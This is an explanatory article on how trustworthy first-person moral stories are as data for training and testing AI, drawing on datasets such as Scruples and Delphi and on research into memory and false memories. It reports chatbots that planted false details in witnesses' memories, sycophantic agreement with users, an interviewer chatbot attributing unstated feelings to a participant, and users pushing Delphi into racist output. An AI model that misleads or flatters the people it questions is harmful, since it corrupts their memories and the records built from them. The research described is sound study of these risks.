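# The Reliability of First-Person Moral Narratives as Data for Training and Evaluating AI

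## What first-person moral narratives are and how AI developers use them

A first-person moral narrative is a person's own account of a real situation in which they made a moral choice. People have long given such accounts to friends, priests, courts and advice columns. Since about 2020, artificial intelligence researchers have also collected thousands of them, many from the internet. They use some to train language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Researchers train a model on many stories paired with judgements of who behaved badly, until it can predict the judgement for a new story. They use other accounts for evaluation, giving a trained model a story and comparing its judgement with the one that people gave.

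In both cases, the story replaces direct observation of the event for both the people judging it and the model, so a mistake by the teller can carry over into the judgement. The harm depends on the kind of mistake, because a single account makes several different claims, and some can be wrong while others are right.

### Four claims in one story

The following example is invented. A nurse on a night shift saw a colleague give a drug without first checking the dose. She thought harm unlikely; if someone had asked her for a number at that moment, she would have said 11 per cent. She did not report it. The patient came to harm. Two years later she tells the story:

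> One night I saw a colleague skip the dose check. I thought nothing was likely to come of it. I didn't report her, because she was exhausted and I didn't want to get her into trouble. The patient came to harm. I should have spoken up.

Her first and fourth sentences, and her admission that she made no report, make up the *event report*, which describes what happened and who did what. A ward log or the colleague might confirm or contradict it.

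The second sentence is the *belief report*, which covers what the teller knew or expected when choosing. It is accurate if it fits the 11 per cent she had in mind at the time. She could describe every event correctly and still get her belief wrong, for instance by remembering that she had been sick with worry all night. Nobody could find the mistake by checking a log, because the 11 per cent was never written down.

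Next, the narrator gives a *reason report*, which explains why she chose as she did. She says she acted out of kindness to a tired colleague, but the real reason may have been that she dreaded the paperwork or the colleague's temper. Even then, she need not be lying, since people sometimes sincerely give reasons that did not motivate them.

"I should have spoken up" is the *verdict*, a judgement of whether the choice was right. Readers of the story will form verdicts too. A verdict can't be checked against a record, but it can still be wrong when the other three claims are sound. If the nurse judges her choice wrong only because the patient came to harm, she would have judged the same choice acceptable had the patient been unharmed.

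Checking one claim therefore does little to confirm the others. A researcher who learned from the hospital's files that the dose check was missed would have good reason to believe the report of the event, but little new reason to believe the explanation given for it.

### Accuracy, consistency and two kinds of error

*Accuracy* is how closely an account matches what really happened, what the teller believed or what moved them. *Consistency* is how closely the accounts a person gives at different times match each other. Consistency is far easier to measure, since it takes only two tellings and no outside evidence, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. Suppose the nurse has told her story thirty times and introduced a mistake at the third telling. The next twenty-seven versions may agree perfectly because they all repeat the mistake. Inconsistency is a more useful signal, because if two versions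 contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

Errors can also be random or systematic. *Random error* varies in direction from one account to another, while *systematic error* skews many accounts in the same direction. The error in one account can be written as *b + e*, where *b* is the systematic error shared by all the accounts and *e* is the random error specific to that one. Averaging *n* accounts whose random errors are independent shrinks the typical size of the random part in proportion to 1/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged.

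If 400 nurses all put the risk at 11 per cent and each later misremembers that figure by about 5 points, some upwards and some downwards, the average of their recollections will land within roughly a quarter of a point of 11. If knowing about the injured patient has also pushed every recollection up by 15 points, the average will be near 26 per cent, and adding four million more nurses would not correct it. A large dataset averages out random errors, but not a bias that all the recollections share.

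### The forum

The best-known source of these narratives is r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA, a Reddit forum with more than 22 million subscribers, according to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025). Someone describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with a short code and usually an explanation, and other readers vote the replies up or down. The code in the top-voted comment becomes the forum's final verdict, according to *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* (Xi and Singh, 2023).

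The five codes are listed below with each one's share of individual readers' judgements in one portion of Scruples, the first large dataset researchers built from the forum.

| Code | Stands for | Who was in the wrong | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The teller | 29.8% |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody | 4.8% |
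| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 8.9% |
| INFO | More information needed | Undecided | 2.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of judgements (NTA and NAH together) clear the teller. This may be because people who worry about their conduct tend to have behaved well, or because they tell the story in a way that helps them. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. INFO is the only code readers can use to object that the account leaves something out, and they seldom use it.

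Voters also have little to go on except the teller's wording. Xi and Singh point out that the person who writes a post is both its narrator and one of its characters, and can steer readers with sentences that look objective. In the 24,672 posts they studied, all of which commenters had quoted in their replies, passages that made somebody look immature or rude attracted attention and blame. Plain background, such as when things took place, tended to attract less. Adding voters would not fix this, because a crowd can average out its members' own quirks but not the influence of a post they have all read.

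### Scruples and Delphi

For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 of these stories, posted between November 2018 and April 2019, and 626,714 judgements from the comments. The median story had eight judgements. They wanted models to learn how a community would divide over a story, so they had the models predict the full distribution of votes, not just the most common judgement.

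One of the dataset's sample posts shows how little of this material anyone could check. The narrator opened the door to a salesman, recognised the insurance company's uniform, said "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before the man could speak (event report). The narrator was already sure of refusing any offer (belief) and wanted to save them both time (reason). A friend thought this was rude. All seven readers whose votes the dataset records judged the salesman to be in the wrong without having heard from him.

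Lourie and colleagues chose to use real anecdotes. They argued that published fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people meet in daily life, and that workers paid to make up examples leave patterns that models exploit. Because people edit their posts in reply to criticism, the researchers recovered the original wording from copies that a forum bot had saved, and discarded posts with no saved copy. They also read 625 posts and 625 comments by hand to test whether their software had extracted the right text and codes. These steps help the dataset reproduce the posts accurately, but they do not check whether the posts describe events accurately.

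Some of the stories are about something the writer is only considering, because the forum also lets people ask "would I be the asshole?" Scruples marks these posts as hypothetical. They contain beliefs and reasons but no remembered choice, so they fall outside the definition used here.

Delphi is the most famous system whose training data derives partly from the Reddit forum AITA. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built it at the Allen Institute for AI and described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* A user typed in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a short judgement ("it's bad"). It learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a compilation of 1.7 million judgements. For the most part, it did not learn morals from Reddit's stories and votes.

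The main link was an intermediate dataset, *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 30,000 were titles of AITA posts, another 32,000 were titles from a confessions forum, and the rest came from an advice column and a collection of short stories. Paid workers read each sentence and wrote rules of thumb that it brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The dataset used neither the body of the posts nor the forum's votes. About 1.45 million of the Norm Bank's examples come from this dataset. Scruples itself supplied only about 28,000 comparisons, in which crowdworkers had said which of two actions was less ethical.

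The nurse's story would have reached Delphi as something like "not reporting a colleague who skipped a dose check", with a stranger's rule attached and without her 11 per cent or her reason. In the tests in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the Norm Bank scenarios average 57 characters and the AITA posts 2,158, which gives a sense of how much is lost. Delphi's builders had used hardly any belief reports or reason reports, so errors in them had little chance to affect Delphi.

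Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen. But its public demonstration site received more than four million queries, and visitors soon found that they could get it to make racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal statements. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the site added a disclaimer within days and three boxes for users to tick soon afterwards. Jiang and colleagues had presented the system as purely descriptive, a predictor of what people would say. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argued in response that a machine that gives moral judgements inevitably creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend.

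The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is more careful to specify that these judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi is now outdated, but researchers still use its training data, the Norm Bank, to test newer models, for example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

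### Stories that only sound like testimony

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) with examples that read like confessions, such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." Its section on everyday morality mixes two kinds of text that look alike. Paid workers made up about 10,000 first-person scenarios of one or two sentences each. About 11,000 other entries are real AITA posts, each one to six paragraphs long.

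The narratives in the first group are invented, so they can't be judged for accuracy. When a writer makes up a story about feeding a dog, there is no real event to misremember, and the facts are whatever the writer stipulated. A wrong label on one of these items is a mistake about morals or language, whereas a wrong label on a real post may also be a mistake about what happened.

The builders of ETHICS kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement, in order to leave out contested cases. The filter works well for that purpose. It does not pick out the accurate stories, though, and it might even favour one-sided ones, since a post that leaves out the other party's best point is easier to agree about. (Delphi's training data took only the short, invented half.)

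### Interviewing people about their choices

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) went directly to people to find out which values a model should follow when it answers hard questions. OpenAI supported their method, Moral Graph Elicitation. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and intimate, but only intimacy counts as a value because being open matters only for practical reasons.

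The procedure starts with a question that a user might ask a chatbot. In the trial, participants chose one of three: a question about a Christian girl considering an abortion, one about a parent whose son will not do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons of the January 6th rioters. They then said what the chatbot should take into account. Many people answer with slogans, so a chatbot interviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to find the values behind them. It asked what participants had paid attention to when making similar choices, and what good their rule was meant to protect. If those questions did not work, it asked for a personal story about a time when they had lived by the value, or about somebody they admired for it.

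GPT-4 used the participant's answers to write a *values card*: a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The participant could ask for changes. Software then merged cards that expressed the same value.

Participants then voted on short stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows together form the *moral graph*. The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If A beats B and D beats A, D gains from both votes.

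Klingefjord and colleagues ran this process with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants produced a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their value was placed fairly on the graph.

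These last two figures measure satisfaction. They are good evidence that people accepted the process, which was much of what the researchers wanted to know, but they do not measure accuracy. A participant who misremembers a choice and then recognises themselves in a card built on the false memory still counts towards the 89.1 per cent.

The distinction matters because part of the case for the method depends on the reports being accurate. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are harder to fake than slogans because only someone who has lived by a value knows what one attends to when acting on it. This argument requires that people can tell what they attended to. If they reconstruct it afterwards from what sounds sensible, a card could be sincere and detailed but still wrong.

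In one interview published in full, the finished card only loosely matches the participant's story. The chatbot asked the participant, who had begun by calling abortion murder, about a hard decision in which faith had guided them. The participant recalled once thinking they were pregnant, while in college and already a Christian, and said they would have had an abortion because they were "more concerned about myself". The chatbot replied that the participant had been torn between their situation and their faith, which the participant had not said. The participant then said that they had been scared and worried, and that they had since matured in their faith. The card is titled "Religious Adherence" and lists feelings of loyalty and blessing.

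So the card records a value that, by the participant's own account, did not govern the remembered episode, and the episode stopped short of an actual choice. This need not embarrass the method, which is after the values people have grown into. But it makes the card evidence about the participant today. The memory served to get the conversation going. (The participant accepted the card for fellow Christians only, and the chatbot closed the interview without adding the condition.)

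The voting stage used no testimony, since the people in the stories were fictional. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing these stories with real ones about changed values, taken from participants' own interviews. As they say, that would make the process more legitimate, but it would also make the votes depend on whether the stories were accurate.

### Uses since 2025

Newer papers still use AITA posts, mostly to test models. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares models with people on 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 comments on them. It keeps only the comments that blame or clear the teller, 98.6 per cent of the total, and drops those that ask for more information. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had found at fault to test whether models would flatter them, with the top comment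 as a proxy for the truth. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) has models argue over 131 of the most disputed stories in Scruples. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives four models 2,939 posts from early 2025, in original and reworded versions.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose recent posts to reduce the risk that a model had already been trained on them and their verdicts. Developers train language models on huge quantities of web text, including Reddit, so they also use these narratives in general training, without a dedicated moral dataset.

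People wrote the posts for the forum, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) acknowledges that they may not have expected researchers to use what they wrote. They wanted a verdict on a dispute and had no particular reason to record what they had known at the time or how sure they had been.

Some projects have a language model retell the narratives before using them. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses 14,167 AITA posts to find patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can adjust to change its moral reasoning. Because the posts are long, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, first summarised them to keep the essentials and cut the noise. A summariser given the nurse's story would surely keep the skipped check and the injured patient, but it might well cut the sentence about how unlikely the harm had seemed.

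## How accurate memories of real events are, and what suggestion does to them

The nurse has already forgotten most of the night she describes before her story reaches a summariser. It is hard to establish whether the part she remembers is accurate, because ordinary life leaves few records to compare a memory with. Psychologists deal with this in two ways. Some test people's memories of an event whose content the researchers know in advance. Others wait for a big piece of news, record within days how people say they heard it, and ask them again months or years later. The two methods give very different impressions of how good memory is.

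### Recall without prompting

Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, used the first approach. One of their events was a 30-minute audio-guided tour of art and other objects at Baycrest, a hospital and research centre in Toronto. The other was a scripted mask fitting that all hospital employees had to attend. People who took the tour described it two days later. Employees described their fitting at least a month later, and in some cases years later.

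Participants said everything they could remember. The researchers then broke each account into single details, such as an action or the position of an object, and checked every detail they could verify. This let them separately score how much of the experience participants recalled and what share of the recalled details was correct, which people often confuse.

Between 93 and 95 per cent of the details people recalled were correct, and accuracy was no lower for older people or older memories. But people recalled only about a quarter of the experience at best, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable Fidelity as We Age*, and the amount fell with age and delay. Diamond writes in TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?* that 76 per cent of participants made at least one small mistake. Still, about 400 academics, including memory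 scientists, had guessed that people would get at most 40 per cent right.

Suppose an event contains 200 checkable details. At these rates, someone with a good memory of it recalls 50, gets about 47 of them right and 3 wrong, and leaves out 150.

In a moral account, the 150 omissions may do more harm than the 3 errors. A reader's verdict on the nurse could depend on whether her colleague had skipped the check before, or whether a supervisor was standing ten feet away. If she misstates one of these facts, someone might catch the error by checking the ward log or asking the colleague, but if she has forgotten it, nothing in the text shows that anything is missing. AITA voters seldom ask for more information, so they are unlikely to look for the missing fact, and a model trained on the story has no way to obtain it. If the forgotten details tend to be the ones that embarrass the teller, the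 story can be unfair even when every sentence in it is true.

That argument is about typical cases. A single invented detail, such as "she told me she had checked it", can also decide a verdict. At an error rate of 5 to 7 per cent, an account with twenty checkable details will contain about one error on average, though most such errors will be trivial.

The 93 to 95 per cent figure needs care when applied to moral narratives. It covers only details of events that the researchers could verify. They couldn't check what a participant had been thinking in front of a painting, just as nobody can check the nurse's 11 per cent. Diamond also points out that participants weren't exposed to misinformation or leading questions, and had no similar events to confuse with the one they were recalling. They also had nothing to be ashamed of in taking an art tour.

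### Memories of hearing the news

Memory looks far less reliable in studies of public events. In *Memory Distortions Develop Over Time*, Schmolck, Buffalo and Squire (2000) asked college students how they had heard about O. J. Simpson's acquittal for murder, first three days after the verdict and again after either 15 or 32 months. Judged against the students' first accounts, half of the recollections at 15 months were highly accurate, and 11 per cent contained major errors or distortions. At 32 months, only 29 per cent were highly accurate, and more than 40 per cent contained major distortions.

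The longest study of this kind, *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015), surveyed people within about ten days of the September 11, 2001 attacks and again after roughly one, three and ten years. Of the 2,117 people who returned the first survey, 202 completed all four. Six questions were about how people had heard the news: the source, where they were, what they were doing, what they had been doing just before, how they felt, and whom they spoke to first. Psychologists call this kind of memory a *flashbulb memory*. Other questions covered public facts, such as the number of planes.

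For the flashbulb questions, the researchers scored an answer 1 if it matched the one in the first survey and 0 if it did not. The average was 0.63 after 11 months, fell by another 0.07 over the following two years, and then stayed near 0.60 up to the tenth year, so most of the change happened within the first year. People did not notice the change, and their average confidence stayed above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. After ten years, people's confidence was practically uncorrelated with their consistency (*r* = 0.07).

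People's memories of how they had felt were among the least stable parts of their stories. Leaving out the question about feelings raises the ten-year score from about 0.60 to 0.65, which implies that people's answers to that question matched their original ones only about a third of the time. This is a problem for moral narratives, in which people often explain a choice partly by the fear, anger or pity they felt.

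Memory for the public facts followed a different pattern, with accuracy falling from 0.91 to 0.80 in the first year and then holding at 0.81. People also tended to correct their wrong answers about facts, whereas they tended to repeat inconsistent flashbulb memories. For example, the share of people who knew where President Bush was during the attacks dropped from 90 to 60 per cent in the first year, then rose to 85 per cent in the third, shortly after Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* had shown the scene. The film could not remind people where they themselves had been. Similarly, a mistake in someone's memory of a private moral choice can last as long as the memory does, unless someone else was there and points it out.

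### Why the studies seem to disagree

It is tempting to set 94 per cent beside 60 per cent and ask which is the true figure for memory. They measure different things. Diamond and colleagues had a script to check against, so theirs is a measure of accuracy. Hirst and colleagues had only an earlier account by the same person, so their flashbulb score is a measure of consistency, and they are careful to use that word. If someone wrote "radio" in 2001 and "television" in 2011, the mistake could be in the first answer. The researchers assume that an account given within days is fairly accurate, which is reasonable, but they can't show it. (The "highly accurate" recollections of the Simpson verdict are also, strictly speaking, consistent ones.)

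Measured accuracy also depends on how people are asked. In free recall, they can leave out whatever they are unsure of, but when a survey includes a question, they usually answer it. After ten years, all but one of the 202 respondents answered at least five of the six flashbulb questions. A woman who clearly remembers four of the six circumstances but has forgotten the other two would score 100 per cent if she told the story freely and mentioned only those four. With the same memory, she would score 67 per cent if she filled in the survey and guessed the other two wrongly.

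This explains much of the gap between the staged events and the public ones, but not why memories of the Simpson verdict became so much worse between 15 and 32 months, while those of September 11 had mostly stopped changing after a year. Scoring may account for some of this difference, since Schmolck and colleagues classified each recollection as a whole and Hirst and colleagues averaged separate answers. People may also remember the two events differently. Hirst and colleagues could not find what made some people more consistent than others. The strength of people's emotion, how much they had talked about the attacks, and whether they had suffered a personal loss did not predict their consistency after ten years.

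An unprompted post is closer to free recall, so what it does say about events deserves more trust than the flashbulb studies suggest. An interview that works through a list of questions is closer to the survey. The person interviewed will fill more of the gaps, partly with guesses, and may be as sure of the guesses as of the rest of their answers.

### How researchers plant a memory

Unlike these studies, other experiments deliberately tried to mislead participants. Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist most closely associated with this research, showed in the 1970s that witnesses to a filmed car accident gave different estimates of speed depending on whether the question said the cars had "hit" or "bumped" each other. In 1995, she and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to give people a memory of an entire event that never happened. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025)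 reviews the thirty years of work that followed.

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with five times as many people. They published their plans in advance and their data afterwards. Their procedure kept closely to the original:

1. A parent or other older relative describes three real events from the participant's childhood and says where the family used to shop. The relative also confirms that the participant never got lost in a shopping centre.
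2. The researchers write a false story with those details. In one, a five-year-old runs ahead to the sweets aisle of a named shop, can't find her mother, cries, and gets help from an elderly lady.
3. The participant receives all four stories, supposedly from the relative, with the false one in third place, and writes down what they remember of each.
4. One to two weeks later, an interviewer asks for more, with friendly prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".
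5. After another week or two, the interviewer does the same again and then reveals that one story was false.

Loftus and Pickrell judged that 6 of their 24 participants (25 per cent) had come to remember the false event fully or in part. Murphy and colleagues judged that 43 of their 123 participants (35 per cent) had done so, 10 fully and 33 in part.

The rate rose with each round, from 15 per cent in the written answers to 19 per cent in the first interview and 35 per cent in the second. Recall of the real events also rose, from 75 to 87 per cent. An interviewer who keeps pressing can therefore address the problem of omission by recovering things that people at first left out, but the pressing also leads people to report things that never happened.

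In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to implant memories closer to a moral narrative. They told 30 Canadian students that, between the ages of 11 and 14, they had committed a theft or an assault that brought them into contact with the police, although their parents had ruled this out. Over three interviews, the researcher cited the parents as evidence, said that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough, guided the students in picturing the scene and told them to practise every night at home. Shaw and Porter classed 21 of the 30 (70 per cent) as having false memories of the crime.

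That is about three times the usual rate. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, suspected that the 70 per cent combined two groups: students who seemed to remember the crime, and students who accepted that it must have happened and speculated about how. Trained judges got 70 per cent again using Shaw and Porter's criteria, but 30 and 26 per cent using two established schemes that separate memory from belief. Wade and colleagues also asked ordinary readers of the transcripts to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the person was remembering. In the first of two experiments, the average rating was 66 for transcripts classed as memories by the scheme that gave 30 per cent, and 17 for those it reclassified as beliefs.

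Even if only 26 per cent of the students formed false memories, that many gave an apparently sincere first-person account of an offence they had never committed. They did so only after being heavily deceived, and hardly anyone who writes to an internet forum has been through anything similar.

### The dispute over the rates

Murphy and colleagues' open data soon led to a dispute over their figure. The participants had been more cautious than the researchers about calling the event a memory. Asked at the end of the second interview, only 14 per cent said they remembered getting lost, while another 52 per cent said they believed it had happened but did not remember it. When they learned that one of the four stories was false, 85 per cent correctly identified it.

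In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, the British psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin describe their re-examination of the 43 transcripts. They divided the false story into six core details (the age, the place, being lost for a long time, crying, the older woman and the reunion). People recalled about one and a half of these on average, and nobody recalled all six. Twenty per cent of those with a "full" memory and nearly 60 per cent of those with a "partial" one did not explicitly recall being lost. Half of the 43 described something similar that may really have happened to them. One said that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence".

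*Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) describes how Andrews and Brewin then removed people in stages. They dropped those who might have had a real experience, required a minimum number of core details, and considered whether participants themselves said they remembered. This left five people, about 4 per cent of the sample.

| Study | Suggested event | People | Researchers' count | Later or alternative counts |
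|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loftus and Pickrell | Lost in a shopping mall | 24 | 25% | none |
| Murphy and colleagues | Lost in a shopping centre | 123 | 35% | 14% (participants' own reports); about 4% (Andrews and Brewin) |
| Shaw and Porter | Crime with police contact | 30 | 70% | 26–30% (Wade and colleagues) |

Wade, Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that the exclusions throw out real cases of false memory. They argued that people build all their memories partly from general knowledge and bits of other episodes, so traces of a true event in a report do not make the report true. They added that even a low rate can matter in practice. According to Drouin and colleagues, Murphy and Greene objected in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (2025) that the counting gives the name of the shopping centre as much weight as the fact of being lost, and that people would hardly mention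 some of the core details in conversation. For example, no participant with a full false memory stated their age.

Neither side measured very precisely. Szojka and colleagues point out that trained coders often disagreed about how to classify the same transcript. On the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.60 for Murphy and colleagues and as low as 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin. Researchers usually want 0.7 or 0.8.

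Andrews and Brewin have the stronger case on the question that matters in court, which is whether suggestion can readily create a detailed memory of an entire event that never happened. Murphy and colleagues had to exclude 63 people, a third of those who started, because their relatives thought they might really have been lost once. Relatives forget things too, so some of the people who stayed in the study had very probably been lost as well. The 35 per cent also includes some memories with very little detail.

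Which side is right matters less for a dataset of moral narratives, though. If someone really was lost at six and now adds an elderly lady from the researchers' story, Andrews and Brewin would call that a true memory with some borrowed details, while Wade and colleagues might call it a false memory. The event report is wrong about the lady in either case. Both sides accept that such mixtures occur, and they are likely to be much more common in real accounts than entirely invented memories.

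Readers are poor at spotting false memories. Murphy and colleagues gave 1,006 people extracts from the interviews, without warning them that any of the memories might be false. These readers thought the speaker was remembering the false event 39 per cent of the time, but only 14 per cent of the speakers said they remembered it. One speaker hedged nearly every sentence with "I feel like", and then described the old woman's grey hair and navy skirt. A summary of that interview would probably include the skirt but might leave out the hedging.

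### Chatbots that ask leading questions

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, tested how suggestions from software affect memory. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, had them play Pac-Man for a few minutes, and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. The control group had no interview. The second group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail, such as the robbers' car when the robbers had come on foot. The third group answered the same questions from a scripted "police chatbot". The fourth had a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer.

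The researchers had told this last chatbot to confirm the false details. When a participant agreed that a security camera had covered the spot where the robbers left their car, the chatbot said this was correct and that the camera had probably recorded the car and perhaps the robbers' faces. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot said that this answer did not match the records, that the tattoo would have been easy to miss and that few people had noticed it. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

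After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video, and did so again a week later. The percentages below are the average share of the five false details that people accepted. (They are sometimes mistaken for the share of people who were misled.)

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
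| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, the difference between the survey and scripted chatbot groups was small enough to be due to chance, while the GPT-4 chatbot group did significantly worse than both. The chat format therefore seems to have mattered little compared with the feedback. A week later, the GPT-4 group was still the most misled, but the gap between it and the control group had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group's errors had nearly doubled. The first round of questions may have caused this increase, since one of them asked everyone whether a robber had a tattoo.

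The 36.4 per cent figure doesn't estimate how much an ordinary AI interviewer would distort people's memories, because an ordinary one has no instructions to mislead anyone. The experiment also didn't separate memories from beliefs, the weakness Wade and colleagues found in the crime study. Participants rated each detail from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and anything above the midpoint counted as a false memory. Some of them may have remembered a tattoo, and others may just have believed a police chatbot that claimed to have the records.

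In later work, chatbots have both distorted and protected memories, and much depends on whether the chatbot supplies information or asks for it. In an experiment with 180 people, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had a chatbot subtly work false information into its conversations with some participants, which also increased false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the participants were recalling an article of no personal importance to them and were tested straight away. Dando and Adam, in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, built a chatbot that takes a quick first account from a witness through brief, systematic questions. Witnesses who had used it remembered more in a later, full interview.

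### What this means for AI interviewers

The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation told the participant in the abortion interview that they had been torn, which they had not said. Its designers presumably wanted it to sound attentive, and putting a person's answer into better words is a normal way to do that. But it is also a mild form of what the police chatbot did. Although this chatbot had no false details to plant, the person still hears a version of their own past with something added, from a source that seems to approve. Chan and colleagues suspect that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, makes this worse, because a chatbot that endorses a shaky recollection helps to strengthen it.

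Memories of what people felt or believed at the time are probably at greater risk than memories of what happened. A participant in the robbery experiment could in principle have checked their memory against the video, but no one has a recording of how torn they felt in college. In the September 11 surveys, feelings were among the first things to change, even though no interviewer suggested new ones. If a sympathetic chatbot tells the nurse that she must have been worried about the patient, she may well agree, and her 11 per cent will be lost from the record.

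Testing whether an interviewer creates false memories requires knowing what the person remembered beforehand. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) offers one way to know this, using simulated interviewees whose memories a language model writes in advance. At one setting, the memories keep the gist of an event but get dates, names and exact words wrong. Because these errors exist before the interview, they are better for testing whether an interviewer copes with false memories than whether it creates them. A simulated person may also be more or less suggestible than a real one.

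Scale makes the problem worse in one respect. A hundred human interviewers have different habits, so some of the resulting errors cancel out. If a developer sends the same chatbot with the same instructions to 10,000 people, and the chatbot tends to suggest guilt whenever someone hesitates over what they felt, it pushes all 10,000 accounts the same way, which makes the error systematic. But the developer also has 10,000 full transcripts, and can search them to see whether the participant or the chatbot used the word "guilty" first.

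## How people misremember their own wrongdoing

People can distort their memories without an interviewer's influence, and those who have done wrong have a reason to distort them in their own favour. If many of them do, the error is systematic. Researchers have tested for this by giving people a small temptation, recording what they do, and asking them about it later.

### Remembering a selfish choice as a kinder one

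For Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, the temptation was money. They recruited 3,190 people for five experiments and analysed 2,235 of them, leaving out those who failed comprehension checks, doubted that the set-up was real or made extremely large memory errors. (The main results held when they put these people back in.) The procedure was much the same each time:

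1. The participant learns that one person will divide sums of money with anonymous partners. In every experiment but the first, the participant also states what division would be fair.
2. The participant makes five divisions, each with a different partner, choosing what percentage to give in steps of ten.
3. A short maths test takes their mind off the choices. In the laboratory it lasted about five minutes.
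4. In a surprise memory test, the participant states what percentage they gave on average, and earns a bonus for getting it right.

Because the researchers had a record of every choice, they could measure the accuracy of people's memories, not just their consistency. On average, people remembered giving more than they had. The table shows the size of this error as *d*, the average difference relative to how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

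| Experiment | People analysed | Everyone | Gave less than they thought fair | Gave at least what they thought fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 109 | 0.23 | not asked | not asked |
| Second | 234 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Third | 604 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Fourth | 709 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Fifth (no free choice) | 579 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Nearly all of the error came from people who gave less than they themselves thought was fair, whom Carlson and colleagues call violators. Participants who gave little but considered that fair remembered their choices without significant bias.

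This pattern could have an innocent explanation. Someone who can't quite remember what they gave might reason that they usually act fairly, and so report something close to what they consider fair. Suppose Anna thinks 40 per cent is fair and gives 20, while Ben thinks 20 per cent is fair and gives 40. If both fill the gaps in their memory this way, Anna will remember giving more than she did and Ben will remember giving less. If people instead misremember to protect their self-image, only Anna's memory should shift, because Ben gave more than he thought was fair.

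The second and third experiments included 276 people like Ben, whom Carlson and colleagues call exceeders. These people showed no bias towards their own standard. Their errors were about as likely to be upward as downward, whereas most of the violators' errors were upward. This difference is hard to explain by guesswork alone.

In the fifth experiment, participants stated their standard as before, but then learned that they could not choose the amounts. Each time, they moved a slider to a percentage shown on the screen. Without knowing it, each participant was copying the five choices of one person from the fourth experiment. Those who copied a violator did not significantly overestimate what they had sent, so the amounts alone do not explain why violators remembered theirs as higher.

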